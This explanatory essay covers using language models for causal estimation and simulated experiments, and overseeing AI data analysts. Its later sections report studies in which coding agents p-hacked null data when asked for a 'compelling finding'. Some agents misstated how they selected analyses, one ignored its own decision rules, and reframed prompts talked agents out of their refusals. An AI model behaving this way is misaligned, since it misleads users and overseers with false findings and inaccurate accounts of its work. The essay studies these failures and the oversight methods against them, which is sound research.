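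So the critic can separate better estimates from worse ones, at least when the main problem is poor overlap, as in the competition's datasets, where some people have no counterparts in the other group. Those datasets record every confounder, so the result doesn't show how often the critic would pass an estimate biased by an unrecorded one.

The job-training data are a harder test because the confounding is real. The agent received data on the trainees and a survey group, but not the experimental controls, and analysed 20 resampled versions of each dataset. Against a benchmark effect of $1,794, its median error was 19% (about $340) with the CPS and 52% (about $930) with the PSID. The CPS error is well within the uncertainty of the benchmark. When the same model wrote its own analysis code, its errors were often larger than the effect, even when instructed to use a suitable modern method.

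The critic refused to certify 19 of the 20 PSID runs because overlap was so poor. This seems right, since Imbens and Xu got PSID estimates ranging from $4 to $2,420 and found that a comparison was possible for fewer than half of the trainees. The paper does not state how many of the CPS runs the critic certified.

Overlap problems can also be large in Netflix's own work. In one analysis, the model working alone estimated an effect on subscriber retention four times as large as the agent's estimate. Early users of the new entertainment were unlike most subscribers, and the agent had trimmed the data to subscribers with a reasonable chance of being in either group. Nobody knows the true effect, so this comparison doesn't show which estimate was closer.

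Trimming can fix the overlap in the CPS data, and the estimates then look dependable, but they still fail the placebo test on 1975 earnings. The critic's two diagnostics don't include that test, though the agent could easily run it by changing the outcome and dropping the 1975 variables from the controls. On Imbens and Xu's results, a critic that required estimates to pass it would reject the CPS estimates along with the PSID ones. In this case it would be rejecting a fairly accurate estimate, but an overseer without the benchmark could not know that.

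### Checking whether the model recites the published answer

The figure of $1,794 appears in so many papers that a language model may have memorised it. An agent could then score well on the job-training data without estimating anything. Chou and colleagues tested for this by disguising the data and changing the answer:

1. They resampled the people in the dataset, so that no average exactly matched a published one.
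2. They renamed the columns.
3. They added a fixed amount to every trainee's 1978 earnings, or subtracted one. This changed the true effect by the same amount, up to twice the original effect in either direction.
4. They checked whether the model's estimates moved with the change.

The last step amounts to fitting a line:

estimate = a + b × shift

The value of b is 0 if the model outputs a memorised number and 1 if its estimates fully follow the data. The table compares these cases, along with the naive difference in earnings between the trainees and the PSID men. It leaves out the small changes from resampling.

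| Shift added to trainees' earnings | True effect | Recited answer | Naive difference, PSID |
|---|---|---|---|
| −$3,588 | −$1,794 | $1,794 | −$18,793 |
| 0 | $1,794 | $1,794 | −$15,205 |
| +$3,588 | $5,382 | $1,794 | −$11,617 |

When Chou and colleagues pasted the disguised data into the prompt, b was about 0.8, and the estimates were almost never very close to $1,794. When they gave the model only the analysis plan, a small sample of rows and the data file's location, its answers were only weakly related to the shift and were not centred on the true effect. The model was apparently making up numbers rather than reproducing memorised ones.

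A slope of 0.8 rules out simple recitation of the published figure in most runs. Memory could still have a milder influence, since a model that gave the published figure a weight of 20% in every answer would produce the same slope. A model that tended to avoid reporting very large effects might also produce it.

The naive difference in the table has a slope of exactly 1 but is wrong by $17,000 every time. Adding a constant to the trainees' earnings changes the true effect and this estimate by the same amount and leaves the confounding unchanged. The leakage test can therefore detect a memorised answer, but it can't detect bias from confounding.

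The disguise also limits the test, which shows only that the model did not recite the answer when the columns had unfamiliar names. An overseer who wants to know whether the model would recite it when given the original dataset should keep the familiar names and shift only the earnings.

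## Experiments simulated with language models

Netflix's agent estimated effects from records of real people. In an LLM-simulated experiment, a language model also produces the records by answering in place of the participants.

The researcher writes a persona into the prompt, often just the age and sex of a real survey respondent. The researcher then adds the material for one condition, such as a message or a price, and asks the outcome question. A separate conversation repeats this with the same persona and the material for the other condition. The model's answers vary from run to run, so the researcher repeats each conversation many times and compares the averages. In longer versions, the simulated person talks to a chatbot for several turns before rating it.

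Lin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, argue that an experiment simulated with a language model is closer to an observational study and can be confounded in the same way. They argue this even though both conditions start from exactly the same personas, which seems even better than random assignment.

### How identical personas drift apart

The description "a 30-year-old man" fits millions of people, so a language model simulating him fills in the other details from the rest of the conversation, including the treatment. Lin and colleagues give the example of two health-coaching chatbots. One discusses exercise in technical terms, so the most natural replies are those of a serious athlete. The other uses general terms, so the replies may be those of someone who rarely exercises. If the second chatbot gets better ratings, it may be more helpful, or its simulated users may be easier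 to please.

In the simulation, the model generates people's fitness after they meet the coach, whereas in a real trial it is already fixed by then. The model was trained on text about a world in which athletes seek out technical coaches, so its answers mix the effect of having a technical coach with the characteristics of the people who have one.

Lin and colleagues separate the two with a decomposition. Suppose the persona can turn out to be either of two people, with these invented ratings out of ten:

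| | Rating of technical coach | Rating of plain coach | Share of users in technical condition | Share of users in plain condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athlete | 8 | 6 | 80% | 20% |
| Inactive man | 4 | 5 | 20% | 80% |

Each coach has an average rating for each of the two mixtures of users:

| | Users from technical condition | Users from plain condition |
|---|---|---|
| Technical coach | 7.2 | 4.8 |
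| Plain coach | 5.8 | 5.2 |

The experiment produces only the 7.2 and the 5.2, so the technical coach appears to be 2.0 points better. With the users held fixed, it is 1.4 points better for one mixture (7.2 − 5.8) and 0.4 points worse for the other (4.8 − 5.2), an average of 0.5. The rest is selection bias, which is the change in a coach's rating when only the users change. It is 2.4 for the technical coach (7.2 − 4.8) and 0.6 for the plain one (5.8 − 5.2), an average of 1.5:

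true effect = observed effect − average selection bias = 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5

The bias can also hide an effect. Simulating more users does not reduce the bias, because the two mixtures stay different. The "true effect" here is still an effect on simulated people.

### Randomised prices and imagined shops

Gui and Toubia found this kind of confounding in a simulated pricing experiment (*The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, 2025). They priced each of 40 supermarket products at 11 levels, from zero to twice its regular price. They had GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, play the customer 50 times at each price.

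They first asked the model about negative control outcomes, which are things that a randomly chosen price cannot affect. In one prompt, they gave today's price and asked what the customer had paid last time. The model gave a higher past price when today's price was higher. Its answers for the price of a competing product and the number of days before the product expired also rose with today's price. These correlations are plausible in real shops, where cheap goods are often old stock or sit beside other cheap goods, but they should not appear in an experiment that sets the price at random.

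Gui and Toubia then ran the pricing experiment on 991 Americans. As the price rose, fewer people said they would buy. In the simulation, purchases first rose with the price and then fell. The simulated demand curve kept this inverted-U shape even without the price of zero, which may be rare in a model's training data. Perhaps the model treated a very cheap product as a stale one. But the questions about past prices and the purchase decisions came from separate prompts, so the experiment does not prove that the imagined differences caused this shape.

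An obvious remedy is to write the missing facts into the prompt. Adding demographic details improved the curve without fixing it. When the competitor's price was added, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than its rival and refused it otherwise, though many real shoppers never check the rival's price. Adding a variable to the prompt can change the simulated choice, whereas researchers control for a variable in human data after people have chosen. Gui and Toubia also lengthened the personas in stages, from 14 characteristics to 30, and the error relative to another panel's real choices fell at first and then rose again.

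They prefer to tell the model how the experiment works, which they call unblinding. They argue that the usual prompt is ambiguous. "The product costs $4.99. Would you buy it?" could mean what customers do when a shop happens to charge $4.99, or what they do when a researcher sets the price at $4.99. These questions have different right answers, so a single answer can't be right for both, however capable the model is. In the unblinded prompt, they explain that the price is drawn at random from a stated range, and that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know about the design.

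Unblinding reduced the error for every model they tried, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, by between 1% and more than 60%. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on the human answers, testing it each time on types of product that they had left out of the training. The table gives its average error in the probability of a purchase, in percentage points:

| Training | Blinded prompts | Unblinded prompts |
|---|---|---|
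| None | 53 | 40 |
| Human survey answers | 13 | 11 |
| Survey answers plus Amazon purchase records | 23 | 12 |

The blinded simulation did worse than answering "50%" for every product at every price, which could never be off by more than 50 points. Training on human answers helped far more than unblinding did. Unblinding mattered most when the training data also included Amazon records, which list what people bought but not what they declined to buy.

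The unblinded prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers. Some of the improvement may come from the new role rather than the information about the design, and this comparison cannot separate the two effects.

### Race, party and citizenship as negative controls

Gui and Toubia's question about past prices suits a pricing study. Lin and colleagues turn the idea into a general test by asking simulated people about traits that no treatment should change. They ask each question in a separate branch of the conversation so that one answer cannot influence another.

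In their survey experiment, a persona with an age and a sex reads a statement that either calls border security a top concern or stresses what immigrants contribute. The persona then says whether reducing illegal immigration should be a high or a low priority for the government. The negative controls are race, citizenship, political party, ideology and views on five other issues. In two further experiments, a chatbot praises or disparages a book or a film, and the persona says how likely they are to read or watch it. The negative controls are again race, citizenship, party and ideology, plus whether the persona had already heard of the title.

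To measure drift, Lin and colleagues use the total variation distance (TVD) between the two sets of answers:

TVD = ½ × sum over all answers of |share in one condition − share in the other|

Here is an invented example for political party:

| Answer | After border-security statement | After pro-immigrant statement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| Democrat | 25% | 45% | 20 points |
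| Independent | 25% | 25% | 0 |

The absolute differences add up to 40 percentage points, and the total variation distance (TVD) is half of that, or 0.20. This means a fifth of the simulated people in one condition would have to change party for the two groups to match.

Even without drift, chance keeps the TVD above zero, as Lin and colleagues point out. They usually ran each persona 30 times per condition. For a yes/no question that splits evenly, chance alone would then give an average TVD of about 0.10, or about 0.25 with the five runs per condition that they could afford for Gemini 3 Flash. Averaging over many personas does not help, because chance pushes every persona's TVD upwards. Running the same condition twice would give a baseline for the TVD due to chance.

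Besides Gemini 3 Flash, Lin and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, Gemma-4-31B, the much smaller Gemma-3-4B and two versions of Qwen3-30B. They report substantial drift across models and tasks, with some exceptions. For example, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-4B drifted very little in the film experiment. They suggest that weaker models drift less because they are worse at inferring a coherent person from context. If so, the problem would grow as models improve, but the evidence is mixed, since Gemma-3-4B drifted the most in the survey. GPT-OSS-20B also often refused to answer personal questions, and refusals look the same in both conditions.

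Some of the controls are also questionable. A statement about national security could lead a real person to give a higher priority to terrorism, one of the five other issues, so a shift in that answer might be a genuine effect. Race and citizenship don't have this problem.

### Adding attributes to the persona

To reduce the drift, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated people in both conditions about another attribute, pick one of the answers at random and add it to the persona for both conditions. They add two attributes at a time and measure the TVD again after each round.

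In the survey, the first details added to the personas were region, income, education and marital status, and they made the drift worse for several models. Adding religion reduced it, as did adding 20 questions about politics and immigration, such as which cable news network the person watches. Researchers usually build personas from generic demographics, which may make drift worse. With the book and film chatbots, the additions reduced drift for many of the models but did little for GPT-OSS-20B. The estimated effects changed over the early rounds and then settled.

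An estimate that has settled may still be wrong. One of the added questions asks whether America's borders are secure, and a statement about border security could change someone's answer. Fixing that answer in both conditions would remove part of the effect the experiment is meant to measure. Lin and colleagues did not compare their adjusted effects with results from people. Gui and Toubia made that comparison for long personas and found that adding to them eventually made the predictions worse. Lin and colleagues recommend adding only as many attributes as are needed to reduce the drift, which seems sensible, but their test does not show when the answers become less lifelike.

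They also warn that the test is only as good as its controls. In the book experiment, race, party and citizenship barely changed for some models, while the estimated effect kept changing as the personas became more detailed. Someone's interest in a novel probably depends more on how much they read than on their citizenship. The question about having heard of the book was a more sensitive control. A control that is only weakly related to the traits that drift will make the bias look smaller than it is. This is the U-comparability problem from the vaccine studies. Simulation makes it easy to try more controls, because the researcher can ask the same personas any further question.

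### Realistic answers and wrong effects

A more common check is to compare simulated answers with real ones. But a simulation can match the answers better and get the effect more wrong, as in this invented example:

| | Average without message | Average with message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 60 | 61 | +1 |
| Simulation A | 50 | 51 | +1 |
| Simulation B | 59 | 67 | +8 |

Simulation A is ten points too low in both conditions, so its errors cancel in the difference between them. Simulation B is closer to the truth in each condition, but its errors differ, so they do not fully cancel.

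*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, by Li and Ji, shows how often this happens. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received either one of 11 climate interventions, such as a message about the scientific consensus, or none. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku simulated every participant. All three are small models since replaced by newer ones. The outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policies and a task in which people worked to have trees planted, each on a scale from 0 to 100.

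| Average error, in points | Language models | Simple regressions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual answers | 24.3 to 26.1 | 23.0 to 23.7 | 1.07 |
| Effects of the interventions | 8.7 to 9.4 | 4.3 to 4.4 | 2.10 |

The regressions had an advantage because Li and Ji trained them on real answers from every condition, including those of people who had received each intervention. The measured effects are also noisy, with only about 80 people per country and condition, which adds to the errors of both methods. So the ratio of 2.10 illustrates the gap between realism and accuracy, but it is not a fair measure of how well the models forecast.

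Li and Ji then chose a prompt by how well it reproduced the answers of people who had received no intervention, as a researcher without experimental results would have to. The best-fitting prompt included the real answers of six similar respondents, but it made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku and tree planting, the error rose from 8.4 points to 44.2. Another prompt, which had the model reason from a person's values to their beliefs and then to their actions, made the estimated effects more accurate in eight of the nine, although its fit was not consistently better. Answers from an untreated group contain no information about what the treatment does, just as pre-period fit in synthetic control contains none about a shock that arrives after the law.

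The errors were largest for tree planting. Among real participants, belief in climate change was only weakly correlated with how many trees they planted (0.11). In GPT-4o mini's simulations the correlation was 0.39, which suggests that the model predicted people's behavior partly from their beliefs. When Li and Ji reversed a message's argument, the simulated effects on belief and policy support generally fell, as they should, but the effects on tree planting followed no consistent pattern.

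Li and Ji found a similar gap between realism and accuracy in two more climate experiments with 20,785 participants. Nakajima (2026), in *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap*, gives a small example using a game in which each player can cooperate or defect. The average cooperation of sixteen GPT-4.1 personas met a preset standard of realism in three of four versions of the game. But the estimated effect of making further rounds more likely was imprecise, at about 8 percentage points with an interval from −17 to +33. When the model had no persona, replacing and moving one sentence in the instructions raised cooperation from 0 of 40 to 37 of 40.

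### Forecasts of real experiments

The best evidence for simulated effects comes from 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants and compared 476 simulated effects with the real ones. The correlation was 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. The published version, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants and also finds a strong correlation. Memorised results cannot easily explain the correlation, because it remained high for studies that nobody had published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended.

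Other studies of GPT-4 are also fairly encouraging. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts for a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, against 0.87 for 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another.

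A high correlation means that a simulation ranks effects well, but it would be just as high if every prediction were ten times too large. Steve Bickley, of Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary on the published study that the effects GPT-4 predicted were about twice the real size, and that combining its predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. The correlations were lower in a second archive, of 15 very large studies that each tested many interventions, although pooled expert forecasts did no better there.

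Some simulations underestimate human effects, so halving every simulated effect would not be a safe correction. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, simulated readers' responses in experiments from the news site Upworthy and recovered only 39% of the human effect.

### When a prediction of zero passes

Researchers sometimes validate a simulation with the kind of equivalence test that Hartman and Hidalgo proposed for placebo checks. Here the test asks whether the simulated effect is within a stated margin of the human one. It passes if:

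|simulated effect − human effect| + 1.645 × standard error of the difference < margin

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, published in November, point out that a "simulator" that ignores the treatment and always predicts zero can pass this test too. It passes whenever:

|human effect| + 1.645 × standard error of the human effect < margin

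Take a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, a standard error of 0.05 for the human effect and one of 0.01 for the simulated effect:

| Human effect | Prediction | Left-hand side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | Always zero | 0.16 | Pass |
| 0.08 | 0.16 (twice too large) | 0.16 | Pass |
| 0.08 | −0.03 (wrong direction) | 0.19 | Pass |
| 0.15 | Always zero | 0.23 | Fail |
| 0.15 | 0.30 (twice too large) | 0.23 | Fail |
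| 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.09 | Pass |

With a human effect of 0.08, almost any small prediction passes, so only the test on the larger effect can distinguish a good simulation from a useless one. Researchers can check this before running a simulation, since it depends only on the human results and the margin.

Shao and colleagues applied the check to GPT-4's predictions for the 70 American experiments, using 156 comparisons that the original researchers had hypothesised about:

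| | Zero passes | Zero fails |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 passes | 42 | 16 |
| GPT-4 fails | 30 | 68 |

GPT-4 passed 58 comparisons, fewer than the 72 that always predicting zero would have passed. A simulator that didn't respond to the treatments but had as much random noise as GPT-4 would be expected to pass about 61, so the total number of passes is no evidence that GPT-4 predicts anything. However, 16 of its passes were on comparisons where predicting zero fails. These are good evidence that GPT-4 does predict something, because the unresponsive simulator would be expected to get only 1.6 such passes.

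Much of the error comes from the size of the predictions. GPT-4's raw predictions reduced the mean squared error by only 10% compared with always predicting zero. The reduction was 66% after Shao and colleagues rescaled the predictions by a factor chosen using the other studies in the archive. GPT-4's predictions evidently contained a good deal of information about which treatments work, but most of their value for predicting how well treatments work came from calibration against human results.

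Most of the studies in this section used models that were old or small by late 2026. Shao and colleagues also tested a recent one, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on two experiments that told people how many others support action on climate change. The effects on human participants' intentions to speak or act were tiny, at 0.01 and 0.03 standard deviations. Sonnet passed three of the four equivalence tests, but predicting zero effect every time would have passed all four. Qwen and Gemma models passed on one of the targets with effects in the wrong direction.

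Beliefs about other people's views were a harder test, because the information did change them. In one of the experiments, human beliefs moved by 0.35 standard deviations and Sonnet's by 0.07, about a fifth as much. But people who had underestimated support the most revised their beliefs the most, and Sonnet's personas showed this pattern to a similar degree. Shao and colleagues preregistered the check for this pattern, but they added the comparison with zero and singled out the belief result after seeing the data.

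A simulated control group can also score so high that it leaves too little room for the treatment to show its full effect. In another experiment, groups of five people had to pool 30 facts, and an AI facilitator raised the number they mentioned by 2.9. Groups simulated with Sonnet mentioned 27.2 facts on average without a facilitator, so the largest increase the simulation could have shown was 2.8. The simulated increase was 1.0. With Mistral, the facilitator appeared to reduce the number of facts by 1.8.

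### Calibrating simulations with human data

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, criticise the practice of showing that a model reproduces some human results and then using it in place of people in related studies. They cite researchers who reproduced the main effects of trust-game experiments and concluded that language models could be used to study human trust more broadly. They describe an alternative, statistical calibration, which combines simulated answers with some human data and corrects for the differences. *Validating language models as study participants*, a blog post about this work, explains that under explicit assumptions calibration can give more precise estimates than a human-only experiment of the same cost.

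Persson and colleagues at Spotify describe one version. The researcher takes an experiment with real participants, simulates each of them, and fits a model that predicts the real outcome from the simulated one and the person's characteristics. In a new experiment, the researcher simulates every participant and passes the answers through that model before comparing the conditions. The simulated answers need not be realistic, since the fitted model can correct a scale that is too wide or too narrow. A flexible version of this correction raised the estimate in the Upworthy data from 39% of the human effect to roughly 100%. Persson and colleagues also recommend averaging several simulated answers per person, because the noise in a single answer shrinks the estimated effect.

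Calibration has two identifying assumptions. Surrogacy requires the simulated answer to capture everything about the treatment that matters for the real outcome. Comparability requires the relationship between simulated and real outcomes to be the same in the new experiment as in the old one. This second assumption resembles the exchangeability that drug safety researchers need for their controls.

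Surrogacy has a falsification test. If two headlines get the same simulated click rate from the same kind of reader, but real readers click on one more often, the simulation has missed something about the headlines and surrogacy fails. The test needs human results, so researchers can run it on headlines already tested on people but not on new ones. Persson and colleagues conclude that these assumptions are hardest to justify where simulation would save the most, in experiments unlike any already run on people.

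## AI analysts given data with no effect

An overseer can test an AI analyst by giving it data from experiments in which the treatment has no effect and counting how often it reports one. This is easier than checking a simulated experiment, which requires results from real people, because the analyst works from records that already exist.

He and colleagues tested eleven language models on data with no treatment effect. They took real records on Formula 1 drivers, classified advertisements, books sold on Amazon and people who rate beers, and assigned each one to treatment or control by a virtual coin flip. They left the outcomes unchanged, so a "treated" book sold exactly as many copies as it would have otherwise. Each model analysed 240 of these experiments, 60 for each of the four datasets, with a new set of coin flips each time. The researchers told each model that a product team believed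 the treatment worked and wanted to know whether the effect was statistically significant.

### Ten rounds on the same data

An analyst can reduce the noise in a randomised experiment by adjusting for each unit's history, such as a book's earlier sales. Each model had ten rounds to find a good adjustment. In each round the model proposed one, and the software returned the estimated effect, its 95% interval and its p-value on the complete data. In the last round the model submitted an analysis to report, which could be any it had already tried.

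| Procedure | False positives, all models | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| First analysis, proposed before seeing any results | 7.5% | |
| Ten rounds of search on the full data | 11.1% | 9.6% to 12.5% |
| Ten rounds under Lock Before Reveal | 6.8% | 5.4% to 7.9% |

He and colleagues describe the search as doubling the expected rate of 5%. But the models' first analyses already had a rate of 7.5%, so the search added 3.6 percentage points. The excess in the first analyses may be specific to these datasets or random assignments, because it disappeared in a larger check with 2,000 new random assignments across ten tasks. In that check, locked analyses missed the true effect about 5% of the time, and always reporting the most extreme of ten analyses raised that to about 8%. Both comparisons suggest this kind of search adds about three percentage points.

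That is a small increase for ten attempts, since ten independent tests would give at least one false positive about 40% of the time. These analyses were far from independent, because all ten compared the same treated and untreated units and differed only in how they removed noise. An agent that can also choose the outcome or the population has many more ways to get a false positive.

### Locking the analysis before revealing the data

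Lock Before Reveal is a rule about timing. In the zero-effect trials it worked as follows:

1. The software divides the units into ten batches without looking at their outcomes.
2. The model proposes an adjustment, using only what it has learned from earlier batches.
3. The software fits the adjustment to data it has already released, then locks it.
4. The software reveals who was treated in the next batch and what happened to them. It scores the batch with the locked analysis and never revises those scores.
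5. The model sees the results and can propose a different adjustment for the following batch.
6. After the tenth batch, the average of all the scores is the estimated effect.

To see why this keeps the estimate unbiased, consider how the software scores one unit. The locked analysis predicts the unit's outcome with treatment (m₁) and without it (m₀). If the coin is fair and the actual outcome is Y, the score is:

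if treated: m₁ − m₀ + 2 × (Y − m₁)

if untreated: m₁ − m₀ − 2 × (Y − m₀)

If a customer will spend £10 whether treated or not, the true effect is zero. One analysis predicts that this customer will spend £7 with treatment and £6 without, while another correctly predicts £10 in both cases.

| Analysis | Score if treated | Score if untreated | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts £7 and £6 | +7 | −7 | 0 |
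| Predicts £10 and £10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First analysis if treated, second if untreated | +7 | 0 | +3.5 |

Bad predictions make the score noisier but do not bias it, because the errors cancel when averaged over the two sides of the coin. The third row shows what can happen when an analyst chooses an analysis after the coin flips are revealed. Each analysis is unbiased on its own, but choosing between them based on how the coin landed gives an estimate of £3.50 when the true effect is zero. Under the locking rule, the analysis is chosen before anyone sees the flips, so the errors still cancel however the model searches.

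The models under this rule also received running estimates and p-values, so they had much the same incentive to chase significance. When He and colleagues re-ran the adjustments proposed under the rule on the complete data and reported the most significant one, the false positive rate returned to between 8.8% and 12.1%. Because the proposed analyses were the same, it was the order of events that had protected the estimate.

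A simpler precaution is to search for adjustments on one part of the data and estimate the effect on the rest. He and colleagues tried this in experiments with a known effect, using three batches for the search and seven for the estimate. Averaged across tasks, the intervals were 2% to 7% wider than with no adjustment, depending on the model, because losing data widened them more than the better analysis narrowed them. A fuller version of their agent, which keeps every adjustment that improves its predictions on a new batch, made intervals 13% to 17% narrower while using all ten batches.

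Whoever holds the data has to enforce the rule, since a model that can open the complete file can ignore it. The ordinary interval is valid only at a stopping point chosen in advance, so an agent that stopped at the first batch where its interval excluded zero would bring back the selection problem. The errors cancel only when the probability of treatment is known. Nobody knew it in the job-training surveys, so locking would have stopped a search for significance but left the confounding in place.

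### Asking for a compelling finding

*Inference after coding agents* describes a second set of trials in which the agents had far more freedom. They received simulated datasets in which every true effect was zero and were asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, the lowest rate among the four agents tested. GPT-6.1-Sol did so 88% of the time, and the highest rate was 98%. An analyst who tested unrelated hypotheses and reported the best one would have a 54% chance of a significant result after about 15 tests and an 88% chance after about 41.

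These rates are many times higher than the 11% that He and colleagues found. Unlike in that study, though, the agents here could choose what to test as well as how to test it, and they were asked for a finding, which an honest report of no effect would hardly provide.

In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (2026), Asher and colleagues examined the effect of the request's wording in 640 sessions based on four papers. To p-hack is to keep changing an analysis until it gives a significant result. Co-author Andy Hall, a political economist, writes in *AI is already 10x-ing academic research. How do we get to 100x?* that the agents were "surprisingly responsible" and even scolded the researchers for trying to p-hack, but were easy to jailbreak, or talk out of their safeguards. According to He and colleagues, reframing the prompt was enough.

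An agent's refusal to p-hack when asked outright is therefore weak evidence about how it will respond to much the same request in more respectable terms. Few users would ask for p-hacking by name, and the agents in the simulated trials complied when asked for a compelling finding, which sounds like ordinary research.

### Replaying the agent to measure its selection

An overseer can reset an AI agent and run it again to see almost exactly what analysis it would have chosen had the data come out differently, which a reader of a human study cannot do with the researcher. *Inference after coding agents* uses such reruns to correct the p-value of a finished analysis.

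Suppose an agent studying the minimum wage could have looked at teenagers or adults. It reports an effect on teenagers with a p-value of 0.03. If it had settled on teenagers before seeing the data, a p-value that low would occur 3% of the time when the true effect is zero. If it looked first and prefers whichever group shows an effect, low p-values will be more common among the analyses it reports. By Bayes' rule:

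P(p ≤ 0.03, given that the agent picks teenagers) = 0.03 × λ

λ = P(agent picks teenagers, given that p ≤ 0.03) / P(agent picks teenagers)

The second line is the selection multiplier, λ. To estimate it, the overseer draws many subsamples of the data and runs the agent's code for the teenage analysis on each, to find those where the result is at least as favourable as the original. The overseer also reruns the whole agent on subsamples, with the same prompt, to see which analysis it picks. If the agent picks teenagers in 60% of the favourable subsamples and in 20% of subsamples overall, λ is 60/20 = 3 and the corrected p-value is 3 × 0.03 = 0.09. If the agent always picked teenagers, λ would be 1 and the p-value would stay at 0.03.

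In simulations, the correction reduced false positives to nearly 5%. On real data, agents differed widely. Given figures from Card and Krueger's minimum-wage study and asked for the most statistically compelling result, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when it looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same specification every time. In an application on immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search but picked its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. A multiplier of that size would raise a p-value of 0.03 to 0.07.

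An overseer could not have learned this from the agents' own accounts, because some agents selected strongly while claiming they had not. Some also corrected their p-values for the number of analyses they had tried, but this did not solve the problem because the set of analyses they corrected for depended on the data.

The correction deals only with selection. It assumes the test would have been valid if somebody had chosen it in advance. If teenagers' jobs were disappearing for another reason, a corrected p-value would be just as misleading as the original. The correction also assumes that the agent describes its analysis accurately and that its way of choosing becomes stable in large samples. Replaying the agent many times also takes more computation than running it once.

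The method also holds the prompt fixed, so it does not account for a user who dislikes the first answer and rewords the question until a better one appears. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligoric and Shah, 2026) addresses this problem in studies that use language models to generate or label data. It proposes that researchers register their analysis in advance and commit to running it on the next model. Researchers cannot tune a prompt to the output of a model they cannot yet use, so the delay constrains them much as a locked batch constrains the agent.

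### Similar estimates and a different verdict

An agent with sound estimates still has to put them into words. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two agents, Claude Code running Opus 4.7 and Codex running GPT-5.5, test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent completed 20 separate runs per prompt, using the same survey data that 73 teams of human researchers had analysed earlier. The true effect is unknown, but only 8 of 72 human teams had concluded that the data supported the hypothesis.

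One prompt described the agent as a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. This changed some of the agents' methods but barely changed their average estimates, which went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both. Verdicts of "support" rose from 2 to 5 out of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 out of 20 for Codex, increases that could easily be due to chance.

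Another prompt asked the agent to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best matched the hypothesis:

| Agent and prompt | Estimates significantly below zero | Runs concluding "support" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, neutral | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code, told to select | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
| Codex, neutral | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
| Codex, told to select | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's conclusions reversed while its estimates changed little. The share of supportive estimates did rise by seven points, and 20 runs per prompt are too few to reliably detect a modest shift. But a seven-point rise cannot justify conclusions going from 10% support to 90%.

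Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to plans that left out a decision rule, such as requiring four of six outcomes to be significantly negative. Claude Code included such a rule in 11 of its 20 plans under the neutral prompt and 8 of 20 under the selective prompt. The paper's counts suggest that missing rules are only a partial explanation, because none of the 11 neutral runs with a rule concluded "support", but at least six of the eight selective runs with a rule did. Three of the selective runs loosened their criterion. More often the agent seems to have written a rule and then not used it, since only 2 of the 20 conclusions under the selective prompt quoted a rule from the plan, compared with 10 under the neutral prompt.

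Requiring an agent to write down a rule is poor protection if the same agent also decides whether the rule has been met. An overseer can avoid the problem by setting the rule before the analysis and applying it to every estimate the agent computed, including any the agent left out of its summary.

### Placebo tests that never reach the reader

Researchers gain from an insignificant result in a placebo test, because it supports their design, whereas in an ordinary hypothesis test they gain from a significant one. *Selective Reporting of Placebo Tests in Top Economics Journals* (Dreber, Johannesson and Yang, 2023) examines whether this incentive affects what economists publish.

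If every design is sound and economists report every placebo test, 5% of published tests should be significant by chance at the 5% level. Half of those should point in the same direction as the study's main result, the direction most damaging to the authors. Dreber and colleagues preregistered their analysis plan, then searched 11 leading journals from 2009 to 2021. They kept 377 papers in which the authors expected no effect and treated a null result as support for their design. They excluded synthetic control studies and randomised experiments, where "placebo test" usually means something else. The median paper had eight tests. Because tests within a paper are related, Dreber and colleagues calculated the share of significant tests in each paper and averaged across papers.

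| Significant placebo tests | Expected if all designs are sound | Published (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction as the main result | 2.5% | 1.3% (0.9% to 1.7%) |
| Opposite direction | 2.5% | 1.8% (1.0% to 2.6%) |
| Either direction | 5% | 3.1% (2.2% to 4.0%) |

Out of 100 placebo tests on sound designs, about five should be significant. If economists published the other 95 but only three of those five, 3 of the 98 published tests, or 3.1%, would be significant. So roughly two in five significant tests seem to be missing. The true proportion is probably higher, because some of the designs must have been biased, and their tests should have failed more than 5% of the time.

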